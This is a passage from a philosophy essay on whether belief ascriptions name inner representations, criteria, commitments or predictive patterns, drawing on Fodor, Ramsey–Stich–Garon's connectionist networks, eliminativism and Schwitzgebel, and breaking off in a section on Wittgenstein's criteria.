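# What belief ascriptions refer to: inner representations, criteria, commitments, presuppositions or predictive patterns

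## What is asked when we ask whether something has beliefs

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. This is broader than the everyday use, in which "I believe so" often expresses doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, which hardly anyone stops to think about. People report beliefs with sentences of the form "S believes that p", which are called belief ascriptions (or attributions). S is usually a person, but people also talk this way about dogs, infants, companies and chess programs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence, in any of these cases, means that S has something inside it, that S behaves in a certain way, or that S has a certain standing among others.

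The sentence "Ana believes that the last train leaves at 11.40" ascribes a belief to Ana. She leaves a dinner soon after eleven and hurries down the street, and when a friend asks when the last train goes, she answers "11.40". Most people would call the ascription true even though she has never consciously said to herself that the last train leaves then. Philosophers would call hers a standing belief, because she keeps it even while she sleeps or talks about something else, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. A belief is occurrent only while the person is consciously thinking it.

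The content of Ana's belief is what she believes, namely that the last train leaves at 11.40. It can be true or false, and other people can have different attitudes to it. Her friend may doubt it, and her host may hope it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that "belief" can mean either a person's state or the content of that state. "Ana's belief made her hurry" is about her state, while "Ana's belief is false" is about the content, which a change to the timetable could make false without changing anything in Ana.

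### Thinking about what does not exist

Ana's belief is about a train. This property of being about something is called intentionality. Despite the name, it differs from acting on purpose. Hopes, fears and memories have it as much as intentions do.

Suppose the railway has withdrawn the 11.40. Ana can still expect it and look for it from the platform, though she cannot board it. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, Chisholm (1952) made the same point with the example of Diogenes, who could look for an honest man even if there were none, but could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. On Chisholm's test, a simple statement is intentional if it uses a noun phrase without implying either that there is or that there isn't anything the phrase applies to. "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" passes. So do statements with "believes" and "expects", but not those with "eats" and "shoots".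 Chisholm admitted that some statements that have nothing to do with minds also pass, such as "This lizard is smaller than a dragon".

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 proposed intentionality as the feature that separates mental phenomena from physical ones. His phrase "intentional inexistence" has led many readers to think he was concerned with objects that don't exist, such as unicorns. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that Brentano instead meant that the object of a thought exists *in* the act of thinking, whether or not the object is real. The idea that the object might not exist came later, in an appendix of 1911, which Crane discusses in *Brentano on intentionality*. Brentano reasoned there that if one house is larger than another, the other house must exist too, but when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking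 need not exist at all". He concluded that thinking might be only "quasi-relational", meaning that it resembles a relation without quite being one.

The later idea is the one that matters for belief ascriptions. If there is no 11.40 train, that train cannot be what makes it true that Ana believes in it. A natural candidate is an internal representation, a state of hers that stands for the train's leaving at 11.40, as a note on the fridge can stand for a dentist's appointment whether or not the dentist has cancelled. But we have no argument for this yet, and other facts about Ana might make the ascription true just as well.

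### Why names do not swap freely

Ordinarily, if two names stand for one thing, either will do. Istanbul is Constantinople, Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* sets this harmless inference beside another of the same form, which treats the Superman stories as fact:

1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly.
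3. So Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The premises are true and the conclusion looks false. Lois's ignorance of premise 1 explains why *she* never draws the conclusion, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the reporter is making the inference, and that inference doesn't depend on what Lois knows about identities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out a second way to reach the puzzle. It uses what Saul Kripke called the disquotation principle, on which anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and also "Clark Kent is not strong". If the names were interchangeable in reports of her beliefs, she would believe both a proposition and its negation. That would make her irrational, but she isn't irrational; she just doesn't know that Clark Kent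 is Superman.

Reports of height and weight cause no such trouble. If Clark Kent weighs 100 kilos, then Superman weighs 100 kilos, whatever anyone thinks. We can even relabel the measurement. If Ana is 170 centimetres tall and the carriage has 170 seats, then it is true, though strange to say, that her height in centimetres is the number of seats in the carriage. A belief report lets us relabel the believer in the same way. If Ana believes that the last train leaves at 11.40, and she is the tallest guest, then the tallest guest believes that the last train leaves at 11.40. Relabelling inside the "that"-clause is risky. If Ana's cousin is driving the last train tonight and Ana has no idea, "Ana believes that the train her cousin is driving leaves at 11.40" sounds wrong.

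It doesn't sound wrong from every speaker, though. The cousin might say "Ana thinks my train leaves at 11.40", and everyone would understand. Philosophers call this a *de re* report, meaning that it is about the thing itself, however the believer thinks of it. They contrast it with a *de dicto* report, which has to match the believer's own way of thinking. On the usual view, "believes" sentences are ambiguous between the two, but most work since the 1980s has challenged that view, often by appealing to the conversational setting.

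According to Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, it is widely accepted that "Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening" does not simply attribute a property to the planet Venus, which is named both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Philosophers disagree sharply about what such sentences do instead. Gottlob Frege proposed in 1892 that a name inside the "that" clause stands for a way of presenting its bearer. "Superman" and "Clark Kent", for example, present one man in two ways.

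Any account of belief has to allow for substitution failure, but substitution failure does not settle which account is right. It may suggest that Lois has two mental labels in her head, one for each name. But Frege himself held that the thoughts sentences express are objective and belong to no one mind. True reports also often leave out how the believer represents things. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", his "I" doesn't indicate how Alice thinks of him. Many people may believe this of him while each thinking of him differently, and one sentence can still report what they all believe. Someone who rejects inner labels can also point out that Lois is ready to do different things when she hears the two names.

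### Meaning, truth and evidence

When somebody asks whether Ana, or a dog, really believes something, it is easy to confuse three questions: what "believes" means, what makes the ascription true, and what counts as evidence for it.

The puzzle about Lois belongs mostly to the question of meaning, since it concerns what a name contributes to a certain kind of sentence. The question of truth is what Ana or her surroundings must be like for the sentence to be true of her. The question of evidence is what entitles someone to make the ascription.

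Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, makes a similar distinction for theories of linguistic meaning. A semantic theory gives the meanings of a language's expressions. A foundational theory explains what it is for an expression to mean anything, and two theorists can accept the same semantic theory while disagreeing about the foundational one. The corresponding distinction for belief is between listing Ana's beliefs and saying what it is for her to have one. Speaks adds that an answer to the foundational question traditionally gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but that a good answer must do more. "x is to the east of y if and only if y is to the west of x" is always true but explains nothing, because neither side is more basic than the other. The same objection would defeat the proposal that Ana believes something just when she is disposed to act as someone who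 believes it would.

People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another, as two of the dinner guests, Marta and Paul, do. Both take "Ana believes that p" to mean that Ana has a certain attitude to the proposition p, and both cite her hurry and her answer to the friend as evidence. Marta thinks these are effects of a record stored in Ana's head, roughly as a fever is an effect of an infection. Paul thinks that believing p is just being ready to hurry, to answer "11.40" and to be surprised by a locked station at 11.30. They agree about meaning and evidence but disagree about what makes the ascription true, and watching Ana for longer won't settle that disagreement.

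A stranger case would make them disagree in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an alien whose internal makeup is unknown. He steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, with dispositions that are perfectly normal by human standards. If surgeons opened him up and found no stored record of any kind, Marta would have to take back the claim that he believes a field goal is worth three points, but Paul would not.

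Conversely, someone could agree with Marta about what makes the ascription true but reject her evidence, because they think only a brain scan could show what Ana has stored.

Behaviour is in any case awkward evidence of belief. In Chisholm's example, a man called Jones takes some words he hears as a sign that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. We might try to describe this in terms of his reactions by saying that he would be surprised if she were not there. But that holds only if he goes to the station, looks for her, would recognise her, and has not mistaken the railway station for the bus terminal. Each of these added conditions reintroduces a psychological term such as "looks for" or "believes". Similarly, Ana's hurrying supports the ascription only if she wants to catch the train. A guest who hoped to be stranded would dawdle because of the same belief. Chisholm concluded only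 that the presumption lies with those who think such vocabulary indispensable. His argument counts against inferring beliefs from behaviour one at a time, but it does not show that each belief is a separate thing inside Jones.

Not everyone accepts that all three questions are separate. If some evidence supports an ascription because of what "believes" means, then answering the question about meaning already answers part of the question about evidence.

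### Inner organisation and inner items

Marta's stored record can be described more precisely as an individuated internal representation of p, which is a state that (a) is inside the system, (b) has p as its content, and (c) can be told apart from the states that carry the system's other contents. A timetable on Ana's fridge fails (a) because it is outside her, and her heartbeat fails (b) because it doesn't have p as its content.

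Condition (c) raises most of the difficulties, as a comparison of lists with maps shows. A list of departures has a line for the last train, and you can cross it out without changing the rest. A map of the district represents the station as north of the river and at certain distances from the school and the bridge, but it has no separate mark for each of these facts. Moving the station on the map changes them all together. Some philosophers think the mind represents things more as a map does. If they are right, Ana may represent a great deal internally without having a distinct state for each thing she believes.

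We need to distinguish two claims. The weak claim is that a believer needs enough internal organisation to produce the conduct and thinking that go with belief. The strong claim is that each belief needs its own internal item.

Few would dispute the weak claim as a matter of biology, since Ana's answer has to come from somewhere. It is less clear whether the claim is part of the idea of belief. The example of Rudolfo is meant to suggest that it may not be, since we can perhaps conceive of him without a real brain.

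The strong claim, taken literally, would require people to store infinitely many representations, which nobody has room for. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The usual response is to call a belief explicit if the mind stores a representation with that content, and implicit if the person could quickly derive it from something stored. Because quickness comes in degrees, this leaves no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely work out.

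Daniel Dennett's chess program is a harder case. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, and as a result it nearly always tries to get its queen out early. No line of the program has the content "get the queen out early", or quickly implies it. Most philosophers would not say that the program literally has a belief about its queen, but a person's conduct might come to show a pattern in the same way. If a defender of inner representations counts that pattern as a belief, then belief no longer seems to require an inner representation. If not, the defender must explain why a person who acts in every way as a believer would is not one.

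We can limit the strong claim to a core of explicit beliefs, but then we have to say which beliefs belong to that core. Ana's belief is a good candidate because 11.40 is an arbitrary figure that she must have picked up somewhere and kept, and it is hard to see how she could derive it from anything else she knows. Whether keeping the figure requires keeping it as a separate item is still open.

### Five accounts of what makes it true

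Jerry Fodor argued that belief words name inner states, and that the ascription is true because Ana has a representation with that content which plays the role of belief in her thinking. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein treat her hurry and her answer as criteria, evidence that counts by virtue of what "believes" means. For Robert Brandom, ascribing the belief means holding Ana to a commitment, so that others may ask her for reasons and hold her to what follows. An account that draws on Robert Stalnaker's work starts with what speakers already take for granted, and takes the report to mean that Ana has ruled out certain possibilities. Dennett himself holds that Ana has the belief if we can predict her actions well by treating her as a rational agent who has it.

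Eliminativists think that all five accounts are mistaken because there are no beliefs, and that the sentence about Ana is therefore, strictly speaking, not true.

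## Belief words as names of inner representations

According to the naming view, "belief" is a label for a kind of state inside people, much as "gold" is a label for a kind of metal. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing what gold is. They recognised it by its colour and weight and believed many false things about it, but they were still talking about the metal that chemists now identify by the 79 protons in each of its atoms. On this view, we recognise belief by what people say and do, and psychologists have to find out what it is.

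The word "belief" names a kind of inner state, and a phrase such as "Ana's belief that the last train leaves at 11.40" names one state of that kind, just as "the gold in her ring" names one piece of metal. The ascription is true if Ana has such a state and false if she doesn't, even if she behaves like someone who has it. This is roughly what Marta thinks. On this view, she can talk about beliefs without knowing anything about brains, just as a Roman jeweller could talk about gold without knowing about protons.

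But nobody has weighed a belief as a jeweller could weigh a piece of gold, so a defender of the naming view must give some account of what the state might be. The best-known account is Jerry Fodor's.

### Fodor's theory

Fodor held that to believe p is to stand in a computational relation to a token of a mental representation that means p. A token is a particular instance, so a timetable with the word "train" printed twice contains two tokens of one word. He thought that these representations are sentences in a language of thought that all humans are born with.

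The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the computational part with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer goes into a state that stands for "numerical value 4 in cell A1". If the spreadsheet has a rule that column B is twice column A, the computer then produces another state, which stands for 8 in cell B1. It does this by applying rules to the form of the stored sentence, without having to understand anything. On Fodor's theory, Ana's thinking is similar. She has an inner sentence meaning that the last train leaves at 11.40 and another meaning that the walk to the station takes 20 minutes. From these her mind produces a third, meaning that she has to leave by 11.20.

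To be a belief, the sentence in Ana's head has to be ready for use when she draws conclusions and works out how to get what she wants. Just having it in her head isn't enough, because her host may have the same sentence in his head as a hope. Philosophers often say that a sentence she believes is in her "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory like Fodor's but dislike this metaphor because it suggests that the mind keeps all its beliefs in one place. They think the metaphor was really meant to convey that people can take different attitudes to the same content by standing in different relations to the same representation.

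Fodor argued for inner sentences from two features of thought. Thought is productive, in that we can think an indefinitely large number of things. It is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Both features are easy to explain if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, as we rearrange words. But maps also have reusable parts, and a mapping system that can show a river north of a mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river. So the two features are evidence for representations with reusable parts, but they don't show that these representations are sentences, or that each belief has its own representation.

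A theory like Fodor's also has to explain how the words after "believes that" pick out the right inner sentence. Devitt (1990), in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, favours an answer that goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, that those words serve as a specimen. To say that Jones believes that broccoli causes erysipelas (a skin infection) is to say that Jones has stored, in the way people store beliefs, a sentence of the same sort as "Broccoli causes erysipelas". This account seems to make the problem of substitution manageable. If Jones thinks that Cicero was bald and Tully wasn't, because he doesn't know they were the same man, he has two sets of inner sentences with a different element for each name. That isn't irrational, and the same goes for Lois Lane.

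Still, an ascription can be false even when the believer has the right inner sentence. In another of Devitt's examples, someone points to a horse and says "Tom believes that horse is a winner". Tom has never seen this horse, but he has seen another that he couldn't tell apart from it, and he thinks that one is a winner. The speaker is right about everything in Tom's head that helps to predict what he will do, but the ascription is false because Tom's belief is about the other horse.

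Stephen Stich gave a different account of the specimen in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on folk psychology, the everyday understanding of people in terms of beliefs and desires. He suggested that we use our own minds as the standard when we say "S believes that p". We mean roughly that S is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would play the central role in us if we now said "p" in the ordinary sincere way. The assertion need only be hypothetical, since we understand what it would be to believe that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted it.

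Stich also thought that folk psychology is less specific than Fodor's theory. People ordinarily think of beliefs as complex inner states whose components recur in other states. The concept of water, for instance, is part of both the belief that water is H2O and the desire for a glass of water. But he found nothing in this everyday idea that requires these states to be sentences. He also thought it was "up for grabs" whether the terms of folk psychology denote anything.

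### Acting on one reason out of two

Why think that beliefs are separate inner states in the first place? Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe a way of thinking about reasons that seems to require it. They wanted to show what people ordinarily assume, and they left open whether it is true. Their main consideration amounts to this argument:

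1. Beliefs, together with desires, cause what people do.
2. Someone can have two beliefs, either of which would have led to the same act, and act because of only one of them.
3. If one belief is at work on an occasion and the other is idle, they are distinct states, each able to act without the other.
4. So beliefs are separately active items inside the believer.

Their example for the second premise is Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do it there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Perhaps she goes only because she wants to talk to him. The same can happen in reasoning. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes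 that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used.

Ana could also have two reasons for leaving the dinner, her belief that the last train leaves at 11.40 and her belief that her host wants to go to bed. Perhaps she leaves only because of the train. We can't test this by asking whether she would have left without her belief about the train, because the thought of her tired host might then have made her leave. We seem to mean that only her belief about the train had an effect at the time.

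Some philosophers who take beliefs to be dispositions would question the first premise, but I think the argument depends mostly on the third, which is open to doubt.

The argument's premise is that beliefs are active separately, and its conclusion is that they are separate states. A driver can use the district map to find how far the station is from the bridge while ignoring the school. The driver is then using the information about the bridge without using the information about the school, but the map has no separate mark for the station's distance from either one. So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a believer must be able to use some of its information without using the rest.

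Another of Ramsey and colleagues' examples bears more directly on how beliefs are stored. Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. We easily understand this, which suggests that we think of beliefs as things a person can lose one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry could not have had the belief without others about cars, keys and refrigerators. But it is doubtful that he could lose exactly one belief. If he no longer believes that the keys are in the refrigerator, he has presumably also stopped believing that there is something metal in there that belongs to him.

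### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption that beliefs meet three conditions "propositional modularity". Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain, lose or act on one while the others stay as they are. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content and psychological generalisations can mention it, such as the generalisation that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. They also play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour. Propositional modularity therefore requires more than an individuated internal representation of p, because each state must also have its own causal role.

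Many psychological models of memory met all three conditions. In a semantic network of the kind Collins and Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a particular search activated the proposition that cats have paws.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small connectionist network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength, to show that memory could work differently. The network, called Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and six false ones such as "Fish have fleas". They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for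 every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in the training set, that cats have legs (true) and that cats have scales (false).

We can't point to the part of Network A that stores "Dogs have fur". The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections and in its biases, numbers added to the activation of particular units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection strengths and five biases. Many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

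They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the seventeenth proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B instead differed in many places throughout, and no single difference represented the added proposition.

Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Yet these networks have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units and connections. In folk psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group we can generalise about, but a scientist who described the networks only in terms of units and connections would find no such group.

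The conclusion is that if human memory works like this, nothing in us meets the three conditions. It applies only to networks that researchers offer as theories of thinking itself, since a brain might use a network as the hardware for a more conventional system of symbols.

Critics suggested several places where the missing items might be. One suggestion was that each proposition might have a separate but hidden code, much as a word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still be able to erase it without touching the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but thought the critics had to show that it was likely. Another suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network is given that proposition. But this pattern lasts only while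 the network is processing the proposition, whereas most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and have rarely thought about it. A lasting disposition to produce the pattern fits that better. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the network's dispositions are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is idle, whereas Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can be active separately.

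The networks show that a system can retain a fact, even an arbitrary one, without storing it as a separate item. But they were, as their makers said, "tiny toys". They only answered yes or no, had no desires and didn't reason in steps, so they don't show that a system could act on one reason rather than another without having separate items. Some critics also doubted that such networks could ever hold hundreds of thousands of propositions. Language models make that doubt harder to sustain, though whether those models store propositions separately is a further question.

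### If nothing fits the description

If researchers found nothing in human heads that met the three conditions, it might follow that nobody has ever believed anything, or only that people had been wrong about what beliefs are. When chemists gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, they concluded that there was no such substance. But when Copernicus and Galileo overturned the old astronomy, people concluded that they had been wrong about the planets, not that there were none.

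Whether beliefs are more like phlogiston or planets seems to depend on how the word "belief" gets its reference. Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, describes two kinds of theory. On a descriptivist theory, competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits the description or comes close enough. On a causal-historical theory, someone first applied the word to a thing and later speakers learned the word from earlier ones, so it still refers to that thing even if most of what they say about it is false.

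Paul Churchland's 1981 argument for eliminativism relies on a descriptivist theory of reference. He held that belief and desire are theoretical concepts of folk psychology, whose laws include that someone who believes p and believes that p implies q will, other things being equal, believe q. He also held that folk psychology may well be radically false, because it leaves a great deal unexplained, has made no progress for at least twenty-five centuries and has categories that don't match those of the physical sciences. He concluded that there may well be no beliefs. As Pinder points out, this follows only if the laws of folk psychology determine what "belief" refers to. On that theory, the word can still refer if the laws contain a few errors, because a state could come close enough to fitting them, but if the laws are radically false, no state does and the word refers to nothing.

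In 1988, William Lycan was willing to give up much of what people ordinarily think about beliefs without concluding that there aren't any. He expected "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state, which might have only a few of the properties people attribute to it. This would follow from a causal-historical theory of reference, on which "belief" would be like "gold", a word that can refer to gold even when speakers are wrong about what gold is like. Ramsey and colleagues object that the same reasoning would imply that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen, which early chemists described very wrongly. They know of no general rule that separates such cases, and think we have to judge how different the new thing is from the old.

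Lycan's position may also fail to explain what particular belief ascriptions refer to. If Ana's memory worked like Network A, "belief" might refer to the state of the whole network. It would still be unclear what "Ana's belief that the last train leaves at 11.40" referred to, because the same state would also carry her belief that the station is north of the river.

Both sides also face an objection from Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich himself, who have criticised any argument that draws a substantial conclusion from an assumed theory of reference. Philosophers usually support such theories by consulting their own intuitions about what a word refers to in imagined cases. In two studies by these critics, Americans were more likely than Chinese participants to give causal-historical answers. The critics see no reason to trust Western philosophers' intuitions over anyone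 else's, so they think it is unjustified to assume any of these theories. According to Pinder, later experiments suggest that the variation is reasonably robust, but philosophers still disagree about what it means for their methods.

Pinder finds it implausible that we could learn so directly from survey answers whether people have beliefs. He suggests reading Churchland as proposing an explication, a sharper concept to replace a loose one for theoretical purposes. Astronomers did this in 2006 when they adopted a precise definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto but kept the other eight. If Churchland is replacing the everyday concept of belief, he can stipulate that the new concept's reference depends on the laws of folk psychology and defend the stipulation by its usefulness. This protects the argument from the survey results, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that there may be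 no beliefs in the stipulated sense. Someone who thought the most important thing about belief is what believers do could sharpen the concept differently and conclude that people have many beliefs.

Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, distinguishes Churchland's view from a milder eliminativism, on which scientists should replace "belief" with more precise categories while everyone else goes on using it. Moore thinks even this is premature. If scientists did replace the word, that would not make the ascription to Ana false, just as "It's cold in here" can be true although a physicist would want a precise temperature. All these arguments presuppose that folk psychology is a theory, as Frances Egan notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. If people who ascribe beliefs aren't theorizing about what is inside us, no discovery about what is inside us could refute them.

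### Zebras, queens and beer

Even if people have inner representations like those Fodor described, they seem to have more beliefs than representations. Daniel Dennett remarked in 1978 that his audience would not be surprised to hear that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although the thought had probably never occurred to them. Most of us would say they already believed it, but it is hard to see when they would have stored a representation of it. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit, and the example of the eight planets raises the same problem.

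The usual reply is that we store a core of beliefs and derive the others when we need them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a strict version of this view, on which we literally believe only what we have stored. They think experiments could distinguish what we have stored from what we infer. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, should take longer to judge the second claim true. They add that timing is only a rough guide, since it may take longer to retrieve an old password than to work out whether there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush.

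Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent critic of Fodor's approach, complains in a passage quoted by Stephen Downes that the distinction between core and derived beliefs has no practical importance, doesn't match the way people ordinarily ascribe beliefs and has no empirical support. The reaction-time proposal partly answers the last complaint, because it identifies what evidence would support the distinction, but it doesn't answer the one about ordinary ascriptions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that any scientifically respectable version of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and they prefer to trust the science.

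That may be reasonable if we want to know which states psychologists should study, but it is more awkward if we want to know what ordinary ascriptions refer to. Either it is false that Dennett's listeners believed in advance that zebras don't wear overcoats, or it is true because they could easily work it out. In the second case, the ascription is true because of something the listeners were ready to do, and it doesn't name a stored item.

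Dennett's chess program is harder for the naming view to deal with, because we can't treat "get the queen out early" as derived from a core belief. Drawing on Alice's case, a defender of the view might reply that the program has a tendency and not a belief. We can ask whether Alice went to the office because of the e-mails or because of her assistant, but we can't sensibly ask whether the program moved its queen because of a general policy or because of its more specific strategies, since the policy consists only of those strategies.

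This seems right about the program, but we often describe people in the same way. Ana arrives early for trains, checks the departure board twice and never books a tight connection, so her friends say she thinks trains are unreliable. She may never have drawn that conclusion, and each habit may have a different history. If what her friends say is true, at least one belief ascription is true without naming an inner item.

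Schwitzgebel's own example concerns someone whose belief looks ordinary. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025) criticizes "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, believing p requires having a representation with the content p, except in tacit cases. The view also implies that whenever someone acts on a belief, there is an exact fact about which representations caused the action.

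Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, but also that the fridge contains Lucky Lager, that its door probably holds three bottles or more, and that some cheap beer is where it usually is. If such descriptions vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them, and she might agree to any of them without seeming to infer anything. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls the resulting difficulty the Problem of Causal Specification. On the industrial-strength view, some exact number of the billion representations, whether one or many thousands, got her off the couch, and we could find out which only with a future brain scanner. He thinks this is absurd. If we said that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, nobody with a scanner could show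 that she really got up because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door.

A defender might say that Cynthia has a single complex representation, perhaps a labelled map of the fridge, from which all billion contents follow. Schwitzgebel replies that too much would follow from it. A map that contains a triangle entails that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry can have such a map without believing that. And if the map contained a hidden contradiction, every proposition would follow from it. He also doubts that such a complex representation could become active all at once, and if only parts of it do, the defender again has to say which parts.

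The core-and-derived reply somewhat weakens the example. A defender can say that Cynthia stored only a few beliefs, not a billion, and could infer the others so quickly that she wouldn't notice. But the defender would still have to say which few she stored, and it is hard to believe that the truth of an everyday explanation depends on the answer.

The cases of Alice and Cynthia seem to support opposite conclusions, because it makes sense to ask which of Alice's beliefs moved her but little sense to ask which of Cynthia's did. The difference may be that Alice's reasons would guide her differently. If her assistant rang to say that he was ill, she would lose one reason and keep the other. Most of Cynthia's billion beliefs would take her to the same fridge, and would lapse together if she learned that her roommate had drunk everything. If so, the argument from two reasons supports separate states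 only where one reason can lapse without the other, which gives us far fewer states than there are true belief ascriptions.

### Evidence from cognitive science

Like the chemists who settled what gold is, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on the best explanations rather than everyday examples. They argue that we should accept whatever the best explanations of belief require, and that these explanations require representations.

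One piece of evidence is a card-sorting task from the 1950s. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions cover the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the sorters' beliefs about their task. Someone who sees a spade and is looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts has to translate one representation into the other, and negation slows this down. A philosopher who takes beliefs to be dispositions can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but then has to explain that disposition.

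They also cite an experiment that Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a pointless task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell the people waiting that it had been fun. Some received $20 and others $1. Those who received $1 later said that they had liked the task more. On the usual explanation, participants who received $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for a good reason, but those who received $1 could not. Their lie clashed with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun. This explanation works only if beliefs affect one another according to what they are about.

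Finally, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind stores beliefs in separate groups, or fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were more or less parallel. They suggest he could go on holding these inconsistent beliefs because he kept them in different fragments and didn't use them together.

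The card-sorting result is good evidence that the form of a representation matters while someone is using it, and the 1959 result is good evidence that content affects how attitudes change. These results support two of the three conditions for propositional modularity, semantic interpretability and causal role. They give much less support to the third, discreteness, because neither experiment measures how many items the participants had stored or whether each could be removed without affecting the others. Lewis's mistake shows that people don't always combine what they know, but philosophers who reject inner representations also accept that beliefs are fragmented, and a fragment could just as well be a small map as a list of sentences.

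### What Ana has to have

The previous section left open whether Ana could retain the figure 11.40 without storing it as a separate item. Network B shows that a system could. "Fish have eggs" was an arbitrary addition to its training, and nobody could find a part that stored it. So Ana must have retained some information, because she couldn't have worked out the time of the train from other things she knows, but this doesn't show how she retained it.

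The case for a separate item is stronger if Ana left because of the train and not because her host was tired. In that case, something in her that carried the information about the train was active while something else was idle. Nothing in the toy networks could work like this. If such explanations are literally true of a system, it must contain lasting states that carry information, and it must be able to use some of that information without the rest. Ana probably has a representation of the departure time that she can use in this way, and Fodor's theory fits her belief about the train about as well as it fits any belief.

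It does not follow that she has an inner representation for every belief we can truly ascribe to her. She also believes that the last train leaves before midnight, that it leaves after eleven and that it isn't pulled by horses. We probably wouldn't find three more representations in her brain, and nobody at the dinner would take that as a reason to withdraw the ascriptions.

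## Belief ascribed by criteria in speech and conduct

The guests who say that Ana believes the last train leaves at 11.40 are going by what they saw and heard. Marta thinks people have learned from experience to treat such speech and conduct as signs of a stored record. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein think the connection is closer. They hold that someone who couldn't see that rushing for the train and answering "11.40" count in favour of the ascription would not yet have learned what "believes" means.

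### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein explained the idea with a medical example in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students in Cambridge in the 1930s. Suppose doctors use "angina", here the name of a throat infection, to mean an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who is asked why she says a patient has angina may answer that she found the bacillus in his blood. She is then giving the criterion, because having the bacillus is what doctors mean by "angina". If she answers that his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom, which experience has shown to go along with the bacillus. "Anyone with this bacillus has angina" is more or less a definition, while "Anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis and might be false. Wittgenstein added that doctors often use the name of a disease without having decided which of its signs are criteria and which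 are symptoms.

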